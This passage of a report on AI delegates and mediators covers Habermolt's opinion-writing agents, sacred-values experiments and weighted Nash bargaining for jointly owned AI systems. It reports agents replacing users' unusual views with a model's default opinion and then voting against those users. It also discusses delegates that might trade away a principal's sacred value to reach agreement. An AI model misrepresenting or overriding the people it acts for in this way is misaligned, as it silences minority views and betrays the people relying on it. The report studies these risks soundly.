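| On outside software, connected to the site | 0.747 | 107 |
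| After interviewing its user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes in one discussion began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one or so of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents with longer notes wrote slightly more similar opinions. Outside agents probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. This suggests that language models have much the same default view on a topic and that this view can replace the user's.

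The comparison with interviews is less certain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed. People who agree to an interview about a topic may hold more distinctive views on it. Assigning interviews at random would show how much difference they make.

This flattening does little harm to people with common views, because the agent's default is already close to what they think. But it can hurt someone with an unusual view in three ways. The view disappears from the list of opinions, so other agents can't take it into account when they write statements. The user's own agent is less likely to propose a statement that reflects it. And because the agent reads its own opinion before it ranks the statements, it may vote for something the user opposes.

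That vote counts twice against the user, because her side loses a vote and the other side gains one. Suppose five of nine users want a school to allow religious dress and four don't. If one of the five has an unusual religious reason and her agent replaces it with a standard argument for uniform rules, the vote becomes five to four against. The result then depends on how close each person's view is to the model's default, not on outside options or the strength of anyone's case.

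### Who should write the drafts?

Habermolt's agents both write the statements and vote on them, so an agent might write what will win instead of what its user believes. To test whether this does harm, Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others, using the same agents' opinions from ten discussions. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each agent's notes and opinion and decided whether a method's statement represented the user better than a baseline statement from a single model call. The judges also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each method's statement, from 1 to 5.

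| Method | Beats the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Ease of acting on it (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model call (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model call, with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model call, with a prompt to take a strong position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents write and rank; Schulze count (Habermolt) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank; Bradley–Terry count | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
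| Model writes 15 varied drafts; agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Model writes strong positions; agents rank | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents write only from their user's view; agents rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Agents write only from their user's view; AI picks the most acceptable of the top three | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents write only from their user's view; AI picks the most contestable | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

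Both judges found that Habermolt's own method represented users best. Counting the same rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each statement's strength from pairwise choices, changed little, so the Schulze method probably wasn't the reason. The most specific statements were the easiest to act on, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether those statements represented users. It is therefore hard to say how much support a group loses by making a statement more precise.

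Making a mediator's drafts more varied may not help. When a model in the same comparison wrote 15 deliberately different drafts, the winning draft represented users less well than the baseline did. However, the score counts how many users a statement suits, so a statement that meets a minority's main concern could score badly and still be a fairer compromise. Habermolt's statements had also accumulated over weeks, while the other methods produced theirs in one go.

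Both judges relied on what the agents had written and did not ask the users. If an agent has already replaced an unusual opinion with a common one, a generic statement will appear to represent the agent's user well. A better test would ask the users themselves, especially those whose views are furthest from the model's default.

### Corrections that few people make

Some critics of the Habermas Machine want people to have more control over how such systems represent them. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the norms and values built into the machine's design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a common theme in this and other critiques: endorsement is not enough, and people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system uses their contributions.

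Habermolt offers much of this control. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Showing people their predicted rankings, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for the Habermas Machine, might work better because participants there are present and already reading drafts. But if a participant doesn't correct a prediction, that doesn't mean it was right.

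The few users who complained often wanted a weaker claim. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to also mention a second position, and one could not understand the opinion written in their name. Habermolt's instructions may have caused some of these complaints, since they tell agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however". They also allow an agent to say that it has no clear position, which would protect a user with an unusual view better than guessing would.

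When a user corrects an agent's notes, the agent's future opinions can improve, but Low and colleagues found that the opinions it has already given in similar discussions don't change. The user has to find and fix each of those by hand. This work grows with every discussion the agent joins and falls mostly on the people whose views the agent is most likely to get wrong.

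## When values are not for trade: experiments with settlers and refugees

An agent that reports its user's view correctly can still do harm by trading it away. Negotiators normally give up some things to get others they want more. Psychologists call something, such as a holy site or a religious duty, a sacred value if a person refuses to trade it for material benefits, however large. Researchers have tested what happens when someone makes a generous offer for one.

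### A billion dollars a year for a hundred years

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Every deal required a painful compromise that all the respondents opposed. Some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. These respondents, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

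A random third of the respondents read a basic deal. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each population took part in two experiments. These are the deals from one experiment with each:

| Respondents | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
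| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |

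The symbolic concessions were meant to have no practical value. The settlers' basic deal, for example, already specified that Israel would take in no refugees.

Among settlers and students who were not absolutists, the material benefit reduced opposition, as bargaining theory predicts. Among absolutists in all three populations, it increased anger and support for violent opposition. In the other experiment with settlers, the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism rather than money, and absolutists still reacted worse to the deal that included it.

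Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. Respondents did not become more confident that the deals would work, so the concessions probably did not calm them by making peace look more likely.

But less anger does not mean that people would agree to a deal, and nobody in these surveys had to accept or reject a real one. Still, the main finding does not seem specific to one conflict. In a summary of his research published by the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that material offers could also backfire with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

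### Negotiating over values and over interests

Most disagreements about values are milder than this, but they still seem to make people worse at finding good deals. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) compared negotiations about interests with negotiations about what is right. People negotiating about interests were less inclined to cooperate and more convinced that one side's gain was the other's loss. Yet they made more trade-offs and achieved a higher combined result for the two sides.

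More time helped mainly in negotiations over interests. Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, found that negotiators under little time pressure got stuck early more often. Those negotiating over interests then began to look for deals that suited both sides, while those negotiating over values did not. AI delegates can keep talking for as long as anyone likes, but if they behave like these people, extra rounds will do little to help them compromise on values.

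Avoiding trade-offs can leave both sides worse off. Suppose two communities must agree on a school's dress code and its timetable. One values getting its way on the dress code at 80 points and on the timetable at 20, and the other values them the opposite way. If each gives way on the issue it cares about less, each gets 80 points, whereas meeting halfway on both issues gives each 50.

Schuster, Majer and Trötschel (2020), in *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like*, found that people who thought of their aims as values were more likely to meet halfway, even though the two sides' values were different but not opposed. In the larger of the two experiments, with 310 participants, they also got worse results, individually and jointly. They saw a clash of values where there was none, which made them less satisfied with the deal, even after the researchers adjusted for what they had gained.

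A mediator could try to change how the parties see each other. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, an experiment with 127 pairs, Harinck and Druckman (2017) asked some negotiators to think positively about the other side beforehand. These negotiators reached higher joint outcomes in conflicts over values than over resources, reversing the usual pattern. Stressing a shared identity did not help.

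In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) encouraged people to be curious, creative and collaborative before they negotiated with a simulated partner. Participants defending values then felt better about the outcome and respected their partner more, but they did not make more trade-offs. An AI mediator that did the same might therefore earn good ratings for a poor compromise.

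### Three assumptions that fail

Nash's formula puts everything a party cares about on one scale, so enough of one thing can make up for losing another. An absolutist denies that anything can make up for losing a sacred value. A modeller could treat that loss as infinitely bad, like the deal-breakers in the student negotiation exercises described earlier. That would explain why settlers refuse to sell land, but not why a larger offer makes them angrier. If giving up the land were infinitely bad, the deal would be equally unacceptable with or without the money. The payment itself seems to have made the deal worse for absolutists, perhaps because it put a price on the land.

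How people respond to risk also suggests that they don't treat such losses as infinite. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, describe an earlier study of values that people said they would not trade. Participants found genetically engineered wheat more acceptable when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. If they had seen the harm as infinitely bad, they would have found both risks equally unacceptable, since any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

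Bargaining theory also assumes that the parties can divide what they are bargaining over, as two musicians can divide playing time. Recognition of a neighbouring people's rights is hard to divide in this way. Nash's model handles indivisible goods by letting the parties agree on a lottery, but tossing a coin for a holy site would probably offend people as much as selling it. Sometimes the wording of an agreement can help. Schuster and colleagues point out that people can agree on a principle such as the sanctity of marriage and still interpret it differently. An AI mediator can draft many versions of a clause quickly, which may help it find one that both sides can read as faithful to their principles.

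The third assumption is that the side that gains from a deal can pay the side that loses. Krier's vision of AI delegates negotiating payments between neighbours depends on this. With absolutists, a symbolic concession may work where money does not. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, they could talk about negotiating the right of return. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also interviewed leaders on both sides and argue that understanding an opponent's sacred values can make agreement possible.

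This changes who has power, because a rich party's money may buy nothing or even hurt its case, while a poor party can have something valuable to offer, such as recognition or forgiveness. But a symbolic concession may require a party to give up something it holds sacred, and a delegate should not offer one without asking the people it represents.

### Who can afford a principle

Money can still help a rich party indirectly, by giving it a better outside option. Tenbrunsel and colleagues had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over a forest. One student represented a logging company that had bought the right to cut four groves, and the other a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. They had to agree on how many groves to cut, how to cut them, and how many educational facilities the company would fund. If they failed, they would go to court. Pairs with strong alternatives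 to a deal read that each side had a 25 per cent chance of losing in court, and pairs with weak alternatives read that each had a 75 per cent chance.

Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, while others wrote a plain one about how they would negotiate. When both sides had strong alternatives to a deal, 21 per cent of negotiations failed after the passionate essays and 4 per cent after the plain ones. When both had weak alternatives, none failed after the passionate essays and 8 per cent failed after the plain ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

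Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such values pseudo-sacred, because people trade them only when their alternatives to a deal are bad. The label may be unfair to people in that position. The tribe would have lost all four groves if it had lost in court, so a negotiator who gave up one grove to save three could have been protecting the sacred land as well as possible.

The experiment is also weak evidence about real convictions. Its score sheet took 800 points from the tribe for each grove cut and added 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities made up for one grove, even though the students' roles told them that nothing could compensate for losing a grove. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Conflict Management* (2009), adds that people in real disputes would probably hold to their principles more firmly than students in a low-stakes exercise.

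Both sides in the experiment always had equally strong or equally weak alternatives to a deal, so it did not test unequal power. If its pattern also holds when power is unequal, the party with the better alternative will hold firm and the other will give way, even if both care equally. A mediator that judges how deep a conviction is by how firmly a party defends it would then mistake a good alternative for a deep conviction.

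### Conviction or tactic?

Calling something sacred can also be a bargaining tactic. Suppose the two communities sharing an assistant have no outside options, so Nash's rule gives each 50 of the 100 points. B then declares that it will reject any rules without a certain clause that guarantees it at least 60 points. If A believes this, the best remaining deal under Nash's rule gives A 40 points and B 60, so B gains 10 points whether or not it was telling the truth.

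The claim would gain B nothing if the clause guaranteed it only 40 points, since an even split already gives it more. If A also declares a clause sacred, and that clause guarantees A 60 points, the demands total 120 and both communities get nothing. A mediator can make the effect of B's claim worse by treating B's minimum as an outside option worth 60 points, because Nash's rule would then give B 80.

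The findings of Ginges and colleagues suggest that a delegate could test the other side by offering money. Someone holding out for a better price would soften, while an absolutist would become angrier. But the respondents in those surveys had nothing to gain by pretending. In a negotiation, a party that expects the test can fake anger, and an AI delegate can write an indignant message as easily as a polite one. The test could also insult a sincere community and make a compromise less likely.

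Rejecting money doesn't prove that anything sacred is at stake either. In *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, researchers offered strangers a cookie. When there was no payment, 39.4 per cent ate it, but only 20.5 per cent did when they were offered two dollars to eat it. People apparently suspected a hidden catch. Suspicion is unlikely to explain all of the absolutists' anger, because the same offers made other settlers and students less opposed. But absolutists may also have been more suspicious of the offers because they trusted the other side less.

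A's delegate could make pretending harder by offering two versions of a deal, one with a payment to B and one with a symbolic concession of no practical value. If B were only holding out for money, it would have to turn down the payment to keep up the pretence. A sincere community would lose nothing by choosing the symbolic version. But a sincere community in urgent need might take the money, and the delegate would wrongly conclude that it had been bluffing. This mistake becomes more likely the poorer the community is.

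A delegate could also ask for reasons. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. The list looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent how a person's values support one another and what justifies them. With such a model, a delegate could ask how a clause follows from a community's other commitments and whether the community applies the same principle to itself.

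This approach could help a delegate understand sincere people, but Edelman and colleagues did not design it to catch liars, and they describe it as mostly theoretical so far. A language model can write a coherent justification for a false claim, and a community with a real conviction may explain it badly. Since none of these tests is reliable, a delegate should probably keep an estimate of how likely a claim is to be sincere. It should probably also look for wording that respects the value before offering anything in exchange.

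### Two personas and a judge

AI developers have begun to train models specifically to settle conflicts of value. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, described one such system in March 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to create 1,100 dilemmas and built a set of 50 personas in 25 opposing pairs, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises. The model they trained was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Training works as follows:

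1. Two copies of the model take opposing personas and discuss a dilemma. Only one copy learns from the result.
2. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have not agreed within seven rounds, the negotiation fails.
3. If they agree, the learning copy writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. A failed negotiation scores 0.
4. The model repeats the same dilemma eight times. Training makes the kind of dialogue that scored above average more likely and the kind that scored below average less likely.

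The score measures "collective agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It does not measure how evenly the personas shared the concessions.

During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of the comparisons where the order of the answers did not change its verdict. The trained model's scores on general tests of reasoning and following instructions stayed about the same.

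Anantaprayoon and colleagues do not report which persona gave up more. They acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that a better evaluation would measure how well the solution satisfies both sides. In one of their examples, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the innocent prisoner. The trained model proposes encouraging the client to confess voluntarily, which GPT-5.2 praised as a realistic synthesis. This gives the first persona everything it wanted, but it helps the prisoner only if the client agrees to confess.

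The scoring also discourages refusal. Suppose seven of the eight dialogues about a dilemma score 4 and one fails, scoring 0. The average is 3.5, so the failure is 3.5 points below average and each success is half a point above it. Training therefore pushes the model away from the failed dialogue seven times as strongly as it pushes towards any one of the others. This is useful when a persona is merely stubborn. But if a delegate trained this way represented someone with a sacred value, it might give that value up because it had learned that failing to agree is the worst result.

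The personas also had no outside options or money, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle unequal parties. It could still show whether the model favours some values over others. Independent judges could rate how much of each persona's original aim survives in the final solution for each of the 25 pairs. The researchers could then swap the personas between the two copies, since the learning copy writes up every agreement and may favour its own side. If data-driven reasoning still prevailed over concern for feelings in most dilemmas after the swap, the model itself would be giving one side an advantage.

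## An AI system owned by two parties: correcting the bargain with weights

If a model that favours neither side uses Nash's solution, the party with the better alternative to an agreement still gets more. For example, if community A can run its own assistant, worth 40 points, while the talks are stalled, Nash's solution gives it 70 of the 100 points of influence. Someone who thinks this unfair could change the formula so that A's gain counts for less.

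### A weight for each party

The weighted Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where the bargaining weights w₁ and w₂ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With a weight of 1/2 each, it is the same as Nash's original solution. Kıbrıs notes that the weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, and that no other rules do.

When two parties divide a fixed number of points, a party's weight is its share of the surplus. If A has weight *w* and gets *x* points, the product is (*x* − 40)^*w* × (100 − *x*)^(1 − *w*), which is largest at *x* = 40 + 60*w*. A gets its usual 70 points with a weight of 1/2, but only 50 with a weight of 1/6, because it keeps the 40 points it could have had anyway and takes 10 of the remaining 60.

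If A's own assistant is worth 60 points, the same calculation gives *x* = 60 + 40*w*. Weights divide only what the parties gain by agreeing, so A gets 60 even with a weight of zero, and no weight can restore an even split.

Economists have given the weights several meanings, but none of them is a correction for unfairness. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that every weighted solution is what Nash's ordinary solution would give if each party consisted of several identical copies. If one person from A and five from B must live under the same rules, the product contains A's gain once and B's gain five times, so A's weight is 1/6. This reading gives two communities of the same size equal weights, so it would justify 1/6 for A only if B had five times as many members.

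Weights can also reflect patience. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied parties who settle because delay reduces the deal's value or because the talks might break down. The later survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the resulting weights. If delay is the main worry, each party's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which the deal loses value for it. If the deal loses 10 per cent of its value a month for A and 2 per cent for B, A's weight is 1/6. If outside events would also end the talks after two months on average, A's weight rises to about 0.46, because both parties face that risk equally.

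In 1972 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used weights to represent a party's uncertainty about its opponent. In the version Binmore and colleagues describe, the weights are the probabilities each side assigns to the kinds of opponent it might face. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have an alternative worth 40 points or none at all, and A bargains the same way in both cases. The solution then maximises √(*x* − 40) × √*x* × (100 − *x*), which gives A about 64 points. If A has no alternative, that is about 14 points more than the 50 it would get if B knew this.

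These weights predict how a bargain will turn out, and they may increase an existing advantage. A rich community can usually wait longer for an agreement, so it would get a larger weight if the weights represent patience. Lowering A's weight to protect B requires a moral reason that bargaining theory doesn't supply.

### Three rules that give 70 and 30

Choosing a different bargaining rule does not remove A's advantage either. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. With A's alternative at 40, A could gain at most 60 points, by taking all 100. B could also gain at most 60, by leaving A with 40. The two gains must add up to 60, so each party gains 30. A therefore gets 70 and B gets 30.

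The equal-gains rule, which Kıbrıs calls egalitarian, gives both parties the same gain over what they would get if they disagreed. Solving *x* − 40 = 100 − *x* again gives 70. Unlike the other two rules, this one compares the parties' utilities directly. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, doubling the scale of the European Union's utility moves the agreed tariff from a half to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed.

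The rules give different answers when one party dislikes risk. These are A's points under each rule, with B's utility either equal to its share of the points or to the square root of that share:

| Rule | B neutral, A has no alternative | B neutral, A's alternative worth 40 | B risk-averse, A has no alternative | B risk-averse, A's alternative worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 70 | 67 | 80 |
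| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 70 | 62 | 77 |
| Equal gains | 50 | 70 | 62 | 82 |

Switching rules changes A's result by about 5 points at most, while the alternative adds 13 to 20 points under every rule. A rule that maximises the sum of the utilities would take no account of the alternative, but it can leave a party worse off than if it had walked away. If B is risk-neutral, this rule ranks all splits equally, because each adds up to 100.

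### A lower weight or a fairer starting point

A mediator could instead leave the weights equal and pretend that neither community has an alternative. This also gives 50 and 50 when A's alternative is worth 40, but the two corrections give different splits when the value of that alternative changes. The last column adds a safeguard that gives A the value of its real alternative whenever that is more than 50.

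| Value of A's alternative | A's points with equal weights | With a weight of 1/6 for A | From an equal starting point | From an equal starting point, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 67 | 50 (A leaves) | 60 |

A weight of 1/6 is right only when A's alternative is worth 40. If A's own assistant becomes worthless, the same weight leaves A with 17 points, and the correction is now unfair to A. The mediator would have to recalculate the weight whenever the value of the alternative changed.

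The equal starting point doesn't need recalculating, but A will leave once its alternative is worth more than 50 points. With the safeguard, A would instead be indifferent between staying and leaving, so the mediator might have to add a point or two.

Neither method can undo a past wrong that still gives A an alternative. In the earlier example, A seized B's servers, and under Gauthier's proviso A would get 30 points and B would get 70. But if A keeps the servers, it can get 40 points by leaving. Someone would have to make A return them before a 30–70 split could last.

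### Owners who disagree about the facts

So far the communities have disagreed only about what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two owners of a joint AI system who also disagree about what will happen. They might be two nations with a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. If they can't agree on how it should act, each may get its own system, which for nations could mean an arms race. Critch asked which policies are efficient, meaning that no other policy looks better to one owner without looking worse to the other.

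A simple design would multiply each owner's utility by a fixed priority and maximise the total. These priorities differ from bargaining weights. If neither owner had an alternative, a bargaining weight of 0.51 would give A 51 of the 100 points, but a priority of 0.51 would give A all 100, because each point would add slightly more to the total if it went to A rather than B.

Critch proved that fixed priorities are enough for an efficient policy if the owners have the same beliefs, but not always if their beliefs differ. An efficient policy must then evaluate each owner's prospects using that owner's own beliefs. After each observation, it must multiply each owner's priority by the probability the owner had given to that observation, so the owner who predicted better gains priority.

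In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to half a cake. No robot with fixed priorities can follow this policy, and at least one of them would expect less from whatever it does instead.

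The policy can be worked out step by step by updating the priorities. Alice and Bob start with priorities of 0.5 each. If the cake looks red, Alice's priority becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

The two communities could make a similar bet without noticing. Suppose they start with equal priorities and introduce a new content filter. Each month, A thinks complaints have an 80 per cent chance of falling, and B thinks the chance is 40 per cent. If complaints fall for three months in a row, A's priority becomes eight times B's, because each fall doubles the ratio. The assistant would then favour A's values even on questions unrelated to the filter, such as how to talk about religion. Critch admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive,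 but both communities would have accepted it beforehand because each expected to win.

Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the cake is really as likely to look red as green, they will each get 15 on average, less than the 20 they would each get by splitting it. The policy is efficient only according to the beliefs they held when they agreed to it.

This matters when power is unequal, because a rich party can pay for better forecasts. Even if the communities start with equal priorities, A would tend to gain control over time if it could afford better data and analysts. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice had not, she might prefer to trade some control for his information rather than bet against him. The communities could also agree on a minimum for each priority, but each would then give up part of what it expected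 to win.

Critch's result also does not determine the owners' starting priorities. A policy that serves one owner and ignores the other is efficient too. Critch lists outside options and honest reporting among the problems still to solve. An owner who has lost most of its priority may find its outside option more attractive than it did at the start, so the policy would last only if both owners had bound themselves to it.

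### What people choose as the best compromise

In the experiment on health proposals described earlier, Moore and colleagues tested whether Nash's rule matches people's idea of a compromise. Each of the three groups had 33 members, and participants saw 18 scenarios in which the largest sum and the largest product pointed to different proposals. Each scenario came in four versions, about waiting times, travel times, years of life or costs. Three people answered each version, which makes 216 answers for each way of presenting the numbers:

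| Presentation | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Bar chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Three-dimensional boxes | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |

The product matched people's choices best when they saw the bar chart, even though the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area there, so people don't seem to have picked whatever looked biggest. Many probably struggled when they saw only numbers. In other scenarios, where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers without a chart were for that proposal, not far above the 44 expected from guessing.

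The product also did better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, and better than a rule that maximises the worst-off group's result. But the choice of rule matters in only some cases. The sum and the product disagreed in 17 per cent of scenarios with randomly drawn outcomes, and in 0.7 per cent of those using data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom self-driving cars should spare.

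The formula that Moore and colleagues used raises each group's outcome to the power of the group's size, so it is a weighted Nash product in which larger groups count for more. They tested it only with groups that had equal sizes and the same disagreement payoff, so the experiment supports Nash's rule among equals. They did not ask participants whether they would accept 70 and 30 when one side has a better alternative, or would want to correct it.

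Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when the same proposal was best under both rules, it chose that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Claude 3 behaved similarly, while Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5 and another older OpenAI model were closer to guessing. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how a current mediator would choose.

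### Steering an AI system's proposals

A developer need not rely on a model's intuitions and can build the rule into the system. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, did this with a diffusion model, the kind of program that makes images by gradually removing noise. Theirs starts with two random numbers and turns them into a pair of utilities, one for each party:

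1. The program receives each party's disagreement payoff, budget and priorities.
2. In 10 to 15 steps, it removes noise from the two numbers until they resemble the results of past negotiations.
3. During roughly the last third of those steps, it also pushes the numbers towards a larger product of gains and away from any result below a party's disagreement payoff.

Singh and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the product of the two parties' gains by the largest possible product. For example, if each party gained 74 per cent of what it would under Nash's solution, efficiency would be about 54 per cent.

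| Data | Efficiency without steering | Efficiency with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial negotiations | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| People dividing camping supplies | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| People dividing books, hats and balls | 67.5% | 88.7% |

With steering, every proposal left both parties at least as well off as they would have been if the negotiation had failed. Without steering, 6.1 per cent of the proposals for the artificial negotiations left at least one party worse off. According to Singh and colleagues, the program did poorly without steering because it was trained to imitate people, who often settle early for modest deals. An ordinary neural network trained on the camping data reached an efficiency of only 0.03 per cent.

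This method would reproduce A's advantage, because it seeks Nash's solution with equal weights and uses the real disagreement payoffs. Both corrections could be added to it. The steering term adds up the logarithms of the gains, so multiplying each logarithm by a bargaining weight would steer towards the weighted solution. Singh and colleagues suggest running the program again with equal disagreement payoffs to measure how much an imbalance affects the result. For the shared assistant, this would mean comparing 70 points with 50 and attributing the 20-point difference to A's alternative.

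The program requires the disagreement payoffs and priorities as inputs, but these can seldom be known beforehand in a conflict over values. It also outputs two utilities rather than an agreement. Because it uses the same rounded set of possible results for every negotiation, some of the utility pairs it outputs may not match any real division of the supplies, let alone a set of rules.

Language models can propose actual plans, but they may overlook those that benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, and another chose the only plan to go to a vote. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have benefited all three groups. The representative who stood to lose always asked for one of these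 two, yet only 6 of 60 games ended with either. When Ali showed the representative choosing the plan how many groups would gain from each option, 31 games did.

Random choice would have put a plan that benefits everyone to the vote in about 30 games, so the extra information only brought the proposer up to chance. The representatives approved all 37 plans that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have taken points from a group. The veto thus protected each group from losses but did not help it find a plan that benefited it. In an earlier test with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, which removed the veto, and each left some group worse off. Under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited everyone.

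### Who sets the weights?

When A's alternative is worth 40 points, every split that gives A between 40 and 100 points corresponds to some weight, so choosing a weight such as 1/6 amounts to choosing the split rather than applying a principle. A would argue for 1/2 and B for 1/6, and A could threaten to walk away from this argument as easily as from the original negotiation.

Weights are more useful if the parties fix them before they know which disputes will arise. The communities could agree on a single weight to apply to every clause they negotiate over the next ten years, before either knows who will have the better alternative each time. This resembles Rawls's procedure, but it works less well if everyone can already see that A is richer and will usually have the better alternative.

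Training can also set weights without anyone choosing them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse (2026)* analyses a model that developers repeatedly retrain on the outputs its users prefer. When two groups of users want very different outputs, the model ends up maximising a weighted Nash product, with each group weighted by its share of the choices. If A's members make 70 per cent of the choices, 70 per cent of the outputs will suit A, even if the communities are equally large and B's members just use the system less.

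Some economists object to using Nash's rule for arbitration at all. If two people claim an item that can't be divided, an arbitrator following Nash's rule would toss a coin. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a rational arbitrator would do this only if it were indifferent between the two winners, because in standard decision theory a lottery is worth no more than the average of its outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) extends the criticism to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and to any bargaining rule that requires the parties to have equal prospects before the outcome is known.

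The objection is strong if the arbitrator cares only about who ends up with the item. But many people think a coin toss is fairer than handing the item to one of two equal claimants, and the standard theory doesn't let the arbitrator value the toss itself. Unequal weights don't avoid the problem, since they only replace the fair coin with a biased one.

### False reports

A mediator can apply these rules only to what the parties tell it, and they may lie. Lying about one's attitude to risk is fairly harmless. Under Nash's rule, a party that dislikes risk does worse, so it has a reason to hide this. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that, whatever the other side does, each party does best by appearing as unafraid of risk as it plausibly can. Kıbrıs adds that parties dividing a single good then end up with equal shares. If B dislikes risk, for instance, it would get 33 of the 100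 points by being honest and 50 by pretending to be neutral about risk.

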